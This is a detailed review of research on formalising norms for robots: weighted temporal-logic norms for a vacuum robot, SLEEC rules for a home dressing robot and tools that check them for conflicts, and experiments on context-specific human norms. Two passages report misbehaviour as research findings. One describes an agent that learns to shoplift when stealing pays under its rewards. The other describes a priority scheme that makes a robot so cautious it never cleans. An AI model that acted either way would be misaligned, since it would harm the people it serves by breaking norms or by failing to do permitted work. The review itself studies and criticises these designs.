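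The robot shares two rooms with a person. At each step, the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in most scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the battery, and the robot cannot clean while it is docked. The discount factor is 0.99.

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully satisfy. It vacuums for as long as it can and then docks, because a short interruption violates the norm less than a flat battery, which would stop it cleaning forever.

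Next, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200. The robot waits, and if the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it cleans that up.

The robot makes the opposite decision when the floor has broken glass on it. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, but leaving it there injures the person each time they enter the room. Leaving it for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot vacuums the glass.

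In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. If the robot then leaves the glass where it is, the floor stays dirty forever, which costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total, 103.96, is lower than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass.

Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the behaviour reasonable in all four scenarios. Interrupting the call seems reasonable, but it is harder to defend a cleaning robot permanently leaving broken glass on the floor. This result also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for neglecting the floor would alone be 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass.

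The paper reports no trial with a physical robot and no comparison with another method. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the norms, weights and scenarios themselves, so the results show that the calculation works as intended but give little evidence of how the same weights would perform in a real home.

### What a weight commits the robot to

The weights determine how the robot trades one norm violation against another. Injury has 200 times the weight of damage, so the robot would accept up to a 1 in 200 risk of injuring someone to avoid one step of certain damage to itself. A designer who gave injury a weight of 40,000 to put people first might not expect that.

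Discounting has a similar effect over time. An injury certain to happen 528 steps from now carries a smaller penalty than damage to the robot now. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, but the alternatives they discuss have problems too. Without discounting, a violation that never ends has an infinite penalty, so two such violations can't be compared. Averaging the penalty over all time would reduce it to zero for every temporary violation, including an injury.

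The penalty also depends on how long a violation lasts, which Kasenberg and Scheutz admit is probably wrong for real moral norms. It therefore depends on how the designer defines the basic statements. In the glass scenario, the robot counts as damaged only during the step in which the damage occurs, so the penalty is 200. But its health never recovers, so a designer could just as well treat damage as a lasting condition, which would raise the penalty to 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000.

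In the vacuum simulation, the designers set the weights. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* instead infers them from demonstrations, by searching for weights under which the best policy resembles the demonstrator's behaviour. The test used a three-by-three grid and two norms, the first to occupy one cell as much as possible and the second to avoid another cell on the direct route to it. The demonstrator's behaviour changed only when the ratio of the second norm's weight to the first passed about 1.82, 9.5 and 14. Behaviour was the same between thresholds, so the program could infer only a range for the ratio. When the demonstrator's weights were both 0.5, the program inferred 0.668 and 0.332. It still reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in three of four cases, but weights that produce the same behaviour on one grid may produce different behaviour in another environment.

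Whether many small violations should outweigh one large one is a moral question, but here the discount factor incidentally determines the answer. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty for a permanently dirty floor is at most 100, which is less than the penalty for one step of damage. The total for interrupting people forever can reach 500, which is more than the penalty for that step.

In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) let designers decide this explicitly by giving each norm a priority and a weight. No number of lower-priority violations can justify a higher-priority one, and weights matter only between norms of equal priority. If preventing injury has a higher priority than cleaning, for example, no amount of dirt justifies an injury. But this can make the robot more cautious than most people would want, because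 the planner compares expected results, and even a tiny difference in risk at the top priority overrides everything below it. If leaving the dock carried a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone and staying carried none, the robot would never clean anything.

The 2020 version also replaces the count of steps with a yes-or-no penalty for each norm. This solves the problem of the recipient who has moved away, because the planner can record one norm as unfulfilled and still compare policies on the others. However, once the robot has interrupted someone, further interruptions do not increase the penalty.

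### The case against pure logic and pure rewards

Kasenberg and Scheutz object to deontic logic for two reasons. The first is normative explosion, which logicians can block only by weakening principles they would otherwise accept. The second is that purely logical approaches usually assume an action has one certain result, whereas a robot's wheels slip and people move unpredictably.

The second objection seems stronger, since some of the logics that block explosion still support most of the inferences people want. Leaving out the deontic operators also has drawbacks. Kasenberg acknowledges in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) that LTL cannot support complex reasoning about duties. Every norm is implicitly an obligation, so a designer who wants to let librarians talk has to write that permission as an exception in the formula that requires silence.

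They also reject giving the robot a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and letting it maximise the total. They argue that a reward based only on the current state cannot capture norms that depend on what happened earlier, and that reward functions are hard to interpret or transfer to new environments. The approach is still current, and *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* describes reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, as a recent trend in the design of ethical agents.

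Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe an agent in a shop that sells a trinket for $30. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Buying brings a net gain of 30, while stealing brings 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught. Ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing is therefore the better choice for the agent whenever that probability is below 30%. A second agent that learned its rewards by watching the first would learn to shoplift too.

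The robot in this example steals because its designer chose the wrong rewards, not because rewards can't express the norm. A large penalty for leaving with unpaid goods would stop the theft. The robot would also steal if a designer using LTL forgot to include the norm against shoplifting.

The argument about history is correct for rewards that depend only on the state of the world. But adding the automaton's state supplies the missing history. Kasenberg and Scheutz then assign each transition a penalty, which is a negative reward, and the 2020 paper defines a reward function over the combined states of the world and the automaton.

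The vacuum simulation did not need the automata. For a norm of the form G ¬p, the steps to delete are exactly those at which p is true, so the violation cost is the same as a fixed penalty for each of those steps. Three of the four norms have this form. The fourth, about interrupting, amounts to "never talk while the person is talking", plus a requirement that the person keeps falling silent, which the robot can't control. A plain reward function with penalties of 1, 5, 200 and 40,000 should have led to the same choices, as long as the state recorded whether anyone was talking. The simulation therefore doesn't test the claim that LTL can handle norms that reward functions cannot.

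The two forms also overlap in the other direction. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that a program can infer norms from an agent's behaviour even when that agent strictly follows rewards. The remaining argument for LTL is that people can read a formula, change it and ask the robot about it.

### "No item may leave the shop unpaid"

LTL has no variables, so a norm about everything in a shop needs a separate statement for each item. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, use an extension called violation enumeration language (VEL), in which statements can refer to objects. The norm against shoplifting becomes

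⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).

The angle brackets mark o as a "costly variable", meaning that the robot incurs a cost for each object for which it violates the norm. If the formula began with "for every o" instead, a robot that had stolen one item would already have violated the norm and could steal more at no further cost.

In one example, the robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. A second, lower-priority norm requires it to leave with as many objects as possible. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

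A user can then ask why the robot did not leave with everything. To answer, the planner adds "leave with everything" as a norm with the highest priority, makes a new plan, and compares the norms that each plan breaks. The robot replies that it could have taken both items but would have broken a more important rule. If the user asks for details, it says that the violation would have been theft. The planner could not produce this answer from a single total reward, which does not show which norm each penalty came from.

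The researchers showed transcripts of such conversations to 89 people recruited online. Participants found the explanations easier to understand than either near-literal translations of the formulas or vague replies that did not mention particular norms. They also trusted the robot more than one that gave the near-literal translations, but the difference in trust between it and one that gave vague replies was not statistically significant. Nobody in the study interacted with a robot, although Kasenberg reports connecting the software to the language components of DIARC.

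Norms are shorter to write in VEL but no easier to compute. The program converts "every" into a series of clauses joined by "and", and "some" into a series joined by "or", with one clause for each object. For a costly variable, it creates a separate formula for each object, so in a shop with 20 items, the norm against shoplifting becomes 20 formulas.

### How many norms a planner can handle

The number of combined states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of states in each automaton. If a robot's world has 10,000 states and each norm needs a three-state automaton, as the knocking norm did, one norm gives 30,000 combined states and two give 90,000. The 2018 method also needs a separate version of each ordinary action for every combination of norms to keep or suspend.

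| Norms | Combined states | Versions of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 16 |
| 10 | About 590 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | About 35 trillion | About 1 million |

The robot can't reach all of these combinations, but the growth is still exponential. For this reason, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* calls the method impractical on real systems. The 2020 version omits the keep-or-suspend choices, but Kasenberg and colleagues still described its planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains" on their conference poster.

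A single long formula can cause the same problem. According to Tumova and colleagues, the simplest kind of automaton for LTL can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though it is usually much smaller in practice. When actions have uncertain results, the planner may need a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose worst-case size is double-exponential, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n.

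Current planners mostly avoid these limits by solving easier problems. Some accept only formulas that can be decided from a finite stretch of behaviour. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026), for example, interprets LTL over finite sequences, so it needs only an ordinary finite automaton. This suits a robot that works for a limited time, and the 2020 planner uses a similar restriction. Other planners look only a short way ahead or explore a sample of the combined states. Tumova and colleagues note that the faster methods often give weaker guarantees of finding a plan when one exists.

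Planners can now handle very large problems under favourable conditions. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) reports tests with 3 to 18 agents, each with 100 states. Listing every joint state of 18 such agents would take 100¹⁸, or 10³⁶, entries, but for two of the formulas tested, time and memory grew only about linearly with the number of agents. The method relies on identical agents and on formulas that count how many agents are in a region without specifying which ones. Norms are not interchangeable in this way, since a robot that has injured someone is in a very different position from one that has only talked too much. The result is therefore more useful for a fleet of identical robots than for one robot with 20 different norms.

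For a single robot, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to select the norms likely to matter in a given situation. In the example above, narrowing 20 norms to four before planning would reduce 35 trillion combined states to 810,000.

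## Deadlines and durations: rules for a robot that helps people dress

In linear temporal logic (LTL), the norm "if someone asks for help, respond" requires only that the robot respond eventually, so a robot that reaches a fallen person after three days has complied. A designer could build a deadline out of "next" operators, but if each step lasts one second, "within ten minutes" takes 600 of them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) instead attaches a time interval to the operator. Tumova and colleagues describe MTL as LTL with explicit time intervals, interpreted over sequences in which every event has a time.

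If time is measured in minutes, F[0,10] p means that p is true at some point in the next ten minutes, and G[0,10] p means that p is true for all ten minutes.

| Duty | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Start dressing the user within 10 minutes of a request | G(request → F[0,10] start) |
| Maintenance | Stay silent for 30 minutes after the user goes to bed | G(bedtime → G[0,30] ¬speak) |
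| Persisting duty | If 10 minutes pass without a start, start within the next 5 | G((request ∧ G[0,10] ¬start) → F(10,15] start) |

The robot fulfils a deadline duty as soon as it acts, but it can break a maintenance duty at any moment until the period ends. The persisting duty needs its own formula because the deadline formula treats a robot that comes one minute late the same as one that never comes. Once the ten minutes are up, the deadline formula gives the robot no reason to start, although most people would say a late carer still has to come.

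### A dressing rule on three timelines

Lawyers and ethicists seldom write formulas like these, so researchers at the University of York and their colleagues worked with them to develop a language for SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the language to a robot that helps a physically impaired person put on a coat or gown at home. The robot can also open the curtains, detect falls and call a support team.

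SLEEC rules refer to events, which happen at a particular moment, and measures, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them, such as the room temperature. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give this rule for a dressing robot:

"when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen"

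| Timeline | At 9:00 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Request, curtains closed | Dressing starts at 9:07 | The robot has kept the rule |
| Missed | Request, curtains closed | Dressing starts at 9:12 | The robot broke the rule at 9:10 |
| Excepted | Request, curtains open | Dressing never starts | The rule required nothing |

Under the definitions of Feng and colleagues, only the state of the curtains when the user makes the request matters. If the curtains are open when the user asks at 9:00 and someone closes them at 9:01, the robot still has no duty to dress the user until the user asks again. If the curtains are closed at 9:00 and someone opens them at 9:03, the duty remains, and the robot may have to dress the user in full view of the street. An expert who writes "unless curtainsOpen" probably doesn't intend either of these results.

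An "unless" clause can specify its own response, and a further "unless" can override it. When the user asks for open curtains, the robot must open them within 60 seconds. If the user is underdressed, it must refuse within 30 seconds. But if the user is also more than moderately distressed, it must open them after all. The last exception that applies takes precedence, so whoever writes the rule sets the priorities by ordering the clauses.

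In the language, "otherwise" introduces what the robot must do if it misses a deadline. For example, if the robot abandons an attempt at dressing, it has two minutes to agree on another try with the user; otherwise it must call support, provided the user assents. A designer could express a duty that continues past its deadline by adding "otherwise DressingStarted within 5 minutes" to the rule above. The extra five minutes would run from 9:10, so a start at 9:12 would satisfy the rule. However, the robot would then count as fully compliant, as though the deadline had always been 9:15.

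The language is weaker at expressing maintenance norms. A rule can forbid an event for a fixed time. For example, a firefighting drone must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. But experts who tried the language could not write a ban without a time limit, because Getir Yaman and colleagues did not want a rule to disable one of the robot's abilities forever. "Never block the fire exit" is therefore awkward to express in this language, though it is one of the easiest norms to state in LTL.

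### Who writes the rules

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a procedure for writing SLEEC rules. A group starts with principles such as privacy and autonomy and chooses something the robot can observe or do to represent each one, such as asking for the user's assent to represent respect for autonomy. The group then writes simple rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them", and looks for ways that following them could do harm. It adds an exception for each problem it finds and re-examines the revised rule until nobody raises another concern.

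Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers to take part. The five experts in the trial by Getir Yaman and colleagues came from ethics, law, psychology and engineering, and none is described as a carer or as someone who needs help dressing. This matters for rules such as the one that gives the robot two minutes to finish dressing an underdressed user, 90 seconds if the room is below 19 °C and 60 seconds if it is below 17 °C. A lawyer can say that the user should not get cold, but is unlikely to know how fast a robot can pull a sleeve over a stiff arm without hurting someone.

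The experts wrote 14 rules for the dressing robot, but only six relied solely on abilities the robot had. The researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine other abilities, and added seven rules of their own to try out more of the language.

### How a program finds a bad set of rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for describing interacting processes. In this notation, an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores every state a process can reach, then compares the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. A rule is redundant if obeying the other rule always means obeying it too.

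The tool of Feng and colleagues, LEGOS-SLEEC, considers all the rules together. It translates them into a form of first-order logic and asks a solver whether a particular timeline is possible:

| Problem | Is there a timeline in which the robot... | Answer that reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | obeys every rule, and this rule's trigger occurs? | No |
| Redundancy | obeys all the other rules but breaks this one? | No |
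| Unmet concern | obeys every rule, and a listed harm still happens? | Yes |
| Over-restriction | obeys every rule and does something it is meant to do? | No |

For example, suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The designers also want it to be able to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes. Together, the two rules require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so the solver reports an over-restriction.

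Many conflicts arise only in particular circumstances. To find them, the tool searches for a situation in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can no longer avoid breaking one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the tool misses some of these conflicts.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a conflict in the rules for ALMI, a home-care robot. If the robot finds someone on the floor who does not agree to an emergency call, it must not call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off, it must call within two. When the alarm sounds less than two minutes into the ban, the deadline for calling passes before the ban ends. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper about the tool, uses the same example.

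Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict because the ban then always ends before the two-minute deadline. But the user's refusal then counts for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would have protected the refusal better, although the designers would have had to add a measure for smoke, since "unless" clauses refer to measures and the alarm is an event.

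More seriously, the same rule barred the robot from calling for help for someone who was unresponsive, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules before checking for unmet concerns or over-restrictions, because the conflicts can distort the results of those checks.

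### What the checks found

| Case | Rules | Problems found | Time for the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot, Getir Yaman and colleagues | 21 | 3 conflicts, 6 redundancies | At most 2,300 seconds, on a large server |
| Firefighting drone, Getir Yaman and colleagues | 17 | 8 conflicts, 22 redundancies | Not reported |
| Dressing robot, Feng and colleagues | 31 | 1 conflict, 1 unmet concern | 20.3 seconds, on a laptop |
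| Nine systems including that robot, Feng and colleagues | 233 | 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 38 unmet concerns, 2 over-restrictions | Under 50 seconds each, on a laptop |

The conflicts in the first row arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities, and they had little to do with ethics. After the experts resolved these conflicts and the redundancies, 16 of the 21 rules remained.

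The study of nine systems is more informative, because its participants had already reviewed their rules by hand. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its rule set, so a human reader could easily overlook it. More than half of the problems were unmet concerns, which a search for conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules does not cover. (The paper's abstract reports 62 problems, but its detailed results add up to 68.) Participants dismissed six other reported concerns as false alarms. All the participants co-wrote the paper, though they had not developed the tool, and no control group looked for the same problems without it.

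The running times in the table are not a fair race between the tools, since the rules, computers and questions differed.

Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked a model of the dressing robot's software against the rules and found a violation. The software had to call support within a minute of a fall, but if the robot had just abandoned an attempt at dressing, a rule made it wait two minutes for the user to agree to another try. A domain expert chose to relax the one-minute deadline. That seems the wrong choice, because it could delay help for someone who has fallen. Another rule in the same set also requires the robot to call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user withholds assent in a non-emergency. Making falls an exception to the two-minute wait would have been a better repair.

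A valid set of rules still has to affect what the robot does. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, while its overall objectives come from elsewhere. Calinescu and colleagues propose separate guardrail software that monitors events and blocks forbidden actions, so engineers can change a rule without retraining the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rules into classical logic so a robot can reason about them with widely available solvers.

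### Exceptions nobody foresaw

The 31 rules for the dressing robot contain 39 "unless" clauses, and the list of possible exceptions has no obvious end. For example, an underdressed user might want the curtains open to signal to a neighbour for help. The philosopher John Horty, whom Townsend and colleagues quote, doubts "our ability even to formulate such fully-qualified rules with any degree of confidence". Calinescu and colleagues cite a similar remark by Alan Turing from 1950.

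Townsend and colleagues concede the point. They reply that a principle with every possible exception built in would be too long to use or learn. They want instead a finite list of principles that people can keep extending as new cases come up. Calinescu and colleagues add that developers need formal criteria for deciding when a set of rules is sufficient, and robots that can adapt their rules after deployment. They would rather cancel the project than go ahead if the people involved cannot agree on rules or the robot cannot follow them.

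This is a reasonable account of how people should maintain the rules, but a robot that meets an unlisted case before they are updated will follow the existing rule as if no exception applied. The checking tools help only with harms and purposes that somebody has written down. LEGOS-SLEEC could expose the problem with the unconscious person because calling for help in such cases was part of the robot's stated purpose, but it can't take the neighbour into account because nothing about the neighbour was written down.

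### Long deadlines and checks that may never finish

Long deadlines make model checking slow. In the dressing study, each tock stands for one second, and any measure can change from one tock to the next, so every extra second adds many possible states. When Getir Yaman and colleagues doubled all the deadlines, the checks took up to 5,517 seconds. With deadlines four times as long, they took up to 19,123 seconds, and at eight times, the redundancy check for all 21 rules did not finish within six hours. One of the drone rules has a deadline of 24 hours, which is 86,400 tocks.

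A possible remedy is to measure time in the longest unit that divides every deadline in the pair of rules. For deadlines of 120, 90 and 60 seconds, that unit is 30 seconds, so the longest deadline takes four tocks instead of 120. This does not help if one rule has a deadline of a day and the other a deadline of one second.

Slow as it is, this search must end eventually, because time advances in whole units and every measure has a finite range. Some extensions remove that guarantee:

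- **Exact times on a continuous clock.** Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger showed that MTL is undecidable if time is continuous and formulas can require something to happen exactly ten minutes later. With Tomás Feder, they also showed that it becomes decidable again if every interval has some width, such as "between nine and eleven minutes".
- **Quantifiers over an unlimited number of things.** A language that can say "for every visitor, there is a carer who..." without limiting how many there are can run into the undecidability of first-order logic. The logic behind LEGOS-SLEEC has such quantifiers, so its solver may fail to settle some questions, although it finished in all nine case studies.
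- **Continuous measurements.** According to Tumova and colleagues, verification is generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that vary continuously.

### By how much did the robot break the norm?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is useful despite this, because it can express how well a robot has kept a norm. Suppose that noise must stay below 40 decibels during quiet hours, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. With time in hours after 10 p.m., the formula is

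G[0,9] (40 − noise ≥ 0).

The margin, which the literature calls robustness, is the smallest value of 40 − noise during those nine hours. If the robot's noise peaks at 37 decibels, the margin is 3 and the robot has kept the norm, but if it peaks at 44, the margin is −4 and the robot has broken it. At exactly 40, the margin is zero and the norm still counts as kept, so the formula is slightly more lenient than "below 40". For "eventually", the margin is the largest value in the interval instead of the smallest. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two margins.

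A planner can use the margin to choose between plans that all comply. A route that peaks at 37 decibels is safer than one that peaks at 39.5, because a small error in the noise estimate would not turn it into a violation.

The margin depends only on the worst moment, so one beep at 44 decibels scores the same as a whole night at 44. The step-counting penalty for the robot vacuum cleaner had the opposite weakness, since it measured how long a violation lasted but not how severe it was. When norms are combined, the margin also depends on the units. If the robot has 3 decibels to spare on noise and 0.2 metres on its distance from the bed, the combined margin is the smaller number, 0.2. If the designer measures the distance in centimetres, the combined margin is 3. Designers therefore have to put the quantities on a common scale, and a weighted version of STL lets them state how important each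 part is.

Margins can also measure time. Tumova and colleagues mention temporal robustness, which concerns how much delay a formula tolerates. Applied to the dressing rule, it would roughly give the robot that starts at 9:07 a margin of three minutes and the one that starts at 9:12 a margin of minus two. A planner could then rank starting slightly late above not coming at all.

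## Norms indexed by context: the library and the boardroom

The dressing robot works in one home, so all its rules can stay in force at once. A robot that moves between a library, a restaurant and an office needs many more norms, most of them irrelevant in any one place. People seem to manage this effortlessly, and Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, try to explain how by looking at how the mind organises norms and how a context activates them. Researchers at Brown University and Tufts University then ran experiments on people and developed a notation in which a robot stores each norm with its context and a measure of certainty that the norm exists.

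### A network of norms

According to the proposal, people learn norms flexibly, although every norm fits one general logical format. They store norms in an organised structure, activate them depending on the context and keep updating them.

Malle and colleagues suggested in 2019 that norms might form a network in which each node is an instruction to act, with a number for how strongly the community demands it. Each link gives the probability that two norms become active in the same context. Norms that nearly everyone shares are at the core, and weaker or less widely shared ones are at the edge. The network would have many tight clusters, such as the norms for libraries, with short paths between clusters.

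The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund the work. In DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), programme manager Reza Ghanadan added that norms seemed to form a hierarchy. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into a working architecture.

### Two ways to activate a norm

Suppose a robot enters a room with bookshelves, a row of computers and several people reading. Under the first of the two models, the robot combines these features until it can conclude that it is probably in a library. That conclusion activates the whole set of library norms.

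Under the second model, each feature activates its own norms, and the robot never decides which context it is in. People reading activate "keep quiet", for example, and a stranger's phone activates "do not touch". The robot still ends up with roughly the right set of norms, because features of the same context usually occur together.

The first model requires a list of contexts and a reliable way to tell them apart, and one wrong classification activates a whole set of wrong norms. The second needs no such list, but someone has to link every relevant feature to its norms, and the robot might go quiet in a furniture shop because it sees a bookshelf. Both models require the robot to recognise relations, such as who is doing what in which role. In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that artificial agents could not do this, and the multimodal planners that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 still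 often missed the features that mattered.

The two models could also work together. A few conspicuous objects might activate a few norms. The robot would use those norms to infer the context, and then use the context to decide what else to look for. Malle and colleagues think this would work because norms are so specific to their contexts.

### What people named and what they recognised

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) reports two online experiments that provide the evidence for that specificity. In the first, 100 people each looked at four photographs of everyday scenes and typed answers to one of three questions: what one is "allowed", "not allowed" or "supposed" to do there. The eight scenes included a library, a boardroom, a beach and a jogging path.

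The researchers then listed the seven actions people named most often for each scene and question. In these lists, 95% of the prescribed actions and 84% of the permitted ones appeared for only one scene.

In the second experiment, 360 people looked at the same photographs and judged 14 actions for each scene, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. The companion paper, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), gives the results for permissions. People accepted 97.2% of a scene's own actions and 66.1% of those from other scenes. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%.

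People evidently agree on the central norms of a familiar scene and can state them when shown a photograph of it. But the 95% and 84% measure which norms come to mind, and a norm can apply without coming to mind. Walking was not among the seven permitted actions people named most often for the library, yet 91% of those asked said it was allowed there. Malle and colleagues therefore overstated their finding in 2019 when they wrote that 95% of the named norms "applied uniquely to one specific context".

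Prohibitions are much less specific to a scene than prescriptions. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) counted the ten most common answers instead of seven and found that only 48.8% of prohibitions were unique to one scene, compared with 87.5% of prescriptions. People recognised a scene's own prescriptions faster than those borrowed from other scenes (1,087 versus 1,330 milliseconds), but they recognised its own prohibitions more slowly than borrowed ones (1,522 versus 1,374 milliseconds).

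The 2021 paper's explanation is that a scene directly activates what people should do in it, while they look up a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action. People at the beach, for example, don't need to be reminded that murder is forbidden there. A robot could copy this by indexing obligations by context and prohibitions by action. It would probably have to look up prohibitions more often than people do, since its planner may consider climbing over a reading table simply because that is the shortest route.

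None of this shows that norms form a network in the mind. People named widely shared norms slightly earlier than others, which fits the idea of a core, but Malle, Austerweil and colleagues acknowledge that they have no other direct evidence of structure. The experiments also can't be used to choose between the two models of activation, because people who see a photograph of a library both see its features and recognise it as a library. To test the models against each other, researchers would need scenes where people see features of a library but recognise a different place, such as a furniture shop with bookshelves. The eight scenes were also very different from one another, and eight kinds of restaurant would presumably have more norms in common.

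### How sure is the robot that a norm exists?

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. A robot that has never asked anyone whether talking is allowed in libraries could settle on 0.5, and so could a robot that has heard 500 people say it is and 500 say it isn't. Dempster-Shafer theory instead uses an interval between two numbers, belief and plausibility. The belief in a claim is the share of the evidence that supports it, and the plausibility is 1 minus the share that supports the opposite. The first robot's interval is [0, 1], meaning complete ignorance, while the second's is close to [0.5, 0.5]. Scheutz's group also uses such intervals in language understanding.

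Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as D_C^[α, β] A, where D is the deontic operator, C the context and A an action or state. The belief α and the plausibility β concern the operator, so they express how sure the robot is that A really is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in C. The paper gives five examples for a library:

| Norm | Interval | Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted | Centre |
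|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.875 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The centre of the interval is the best single estimate of whether the norm holds. The width is the share of evidence still uncommitted, so it shrinks as the robot learns more. Sarathy and colleagues call the interval for obligatory talking narrow and the one for forbidden talking wider, but both are 0.3 wide and differ only in their centres. The robot has good evidence that talking is not obligatory, but its evidence does not settle whether talking is forbidden.

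The interval does not measure how serious a norm is. If a robot were equally sure that stealing books and yelling are both forbidden, the two norms would have identical intervals. To decide which norm to break in an emergency, the robot would need a second number, such as the weight that Kasenberg and Scheutz attach to each norm.

The notation also lacks the links between operators that deontic logic provides. If talking is forbidden with the interval [0.3, 0.6], it should be permitted with the interval [0.4, 0.7], because permission is the absence of a prohibition. And if being quiet rules out talking, a belief of 0.9 in the obligation to be quiet should produce a belief of at least 0.9 that talking is forbidden, but the table has 0.3. The program learns the norms for each operator separately, so it would not detect these inconsistencies.

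### Learning from a "yes" and a "no"

The evidence can come from a visitor, a librarian or a sign on the wall. For each norm, a source counts as endorsing it, rejecting it or leaving it open, and the designer can give more reliable sources more weight. The program then updates the norm's interval:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new evidence

The same formula applies to plausibility. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. After a plain "yes", the belief and plausibility given the new evidence are both 1, and after a plain "no" they are both 0.

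Suppose a robot knows nothing about whether talking is permitted in the library, and its designer has chosen p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. One visitor says yes and the next says no.

| Evidence | New belief | New plausibility | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| "Yes" | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | [0.1, 1] |
| "No" | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | [0.09, 0.9] |

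If the visitors had answered in the opposite order, the result would have been [0.1, 0.91], because later answers count for slightly more.

Either way, the interval is 0.81 wide. With these weights, every clear answer reduces the width by a tenth, so after 30 such answers the interval is about 0.04 wide, whether everyone agreed or opinion was evenly split. The width therefore reflects how many clear answers the robot has heard, but not how much people disagree.

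Fixed weights also let old evidence fade, which is useful when norms change. A robot that has heard hundreds of people say yes has an interval close to [1, 1]. If the next ten people say no, both ends fall to about 0.35. The interval stays almost a single point throughout, so it indicates almost no uncertainty even as the answers change.

### Fourteen norms and 16,384 hypotheses

Sarathy and colleagues call a set of norms with the same context and the same deontic operator a norm frame. In the library example, "yelling is forbidden" and "talking is forbidden" form one frame. The program learns a whole frame at a time, and its basic hypotheses are the possible combinations of true and false norms. Two norms give four hypotheses: both hold, only the first holds, only the second holds, or neither holds. A frame of k norms has 2^k basic hypotheses, so a frame with one norm for each of the 14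 actions that people judged per scene has 16,384.

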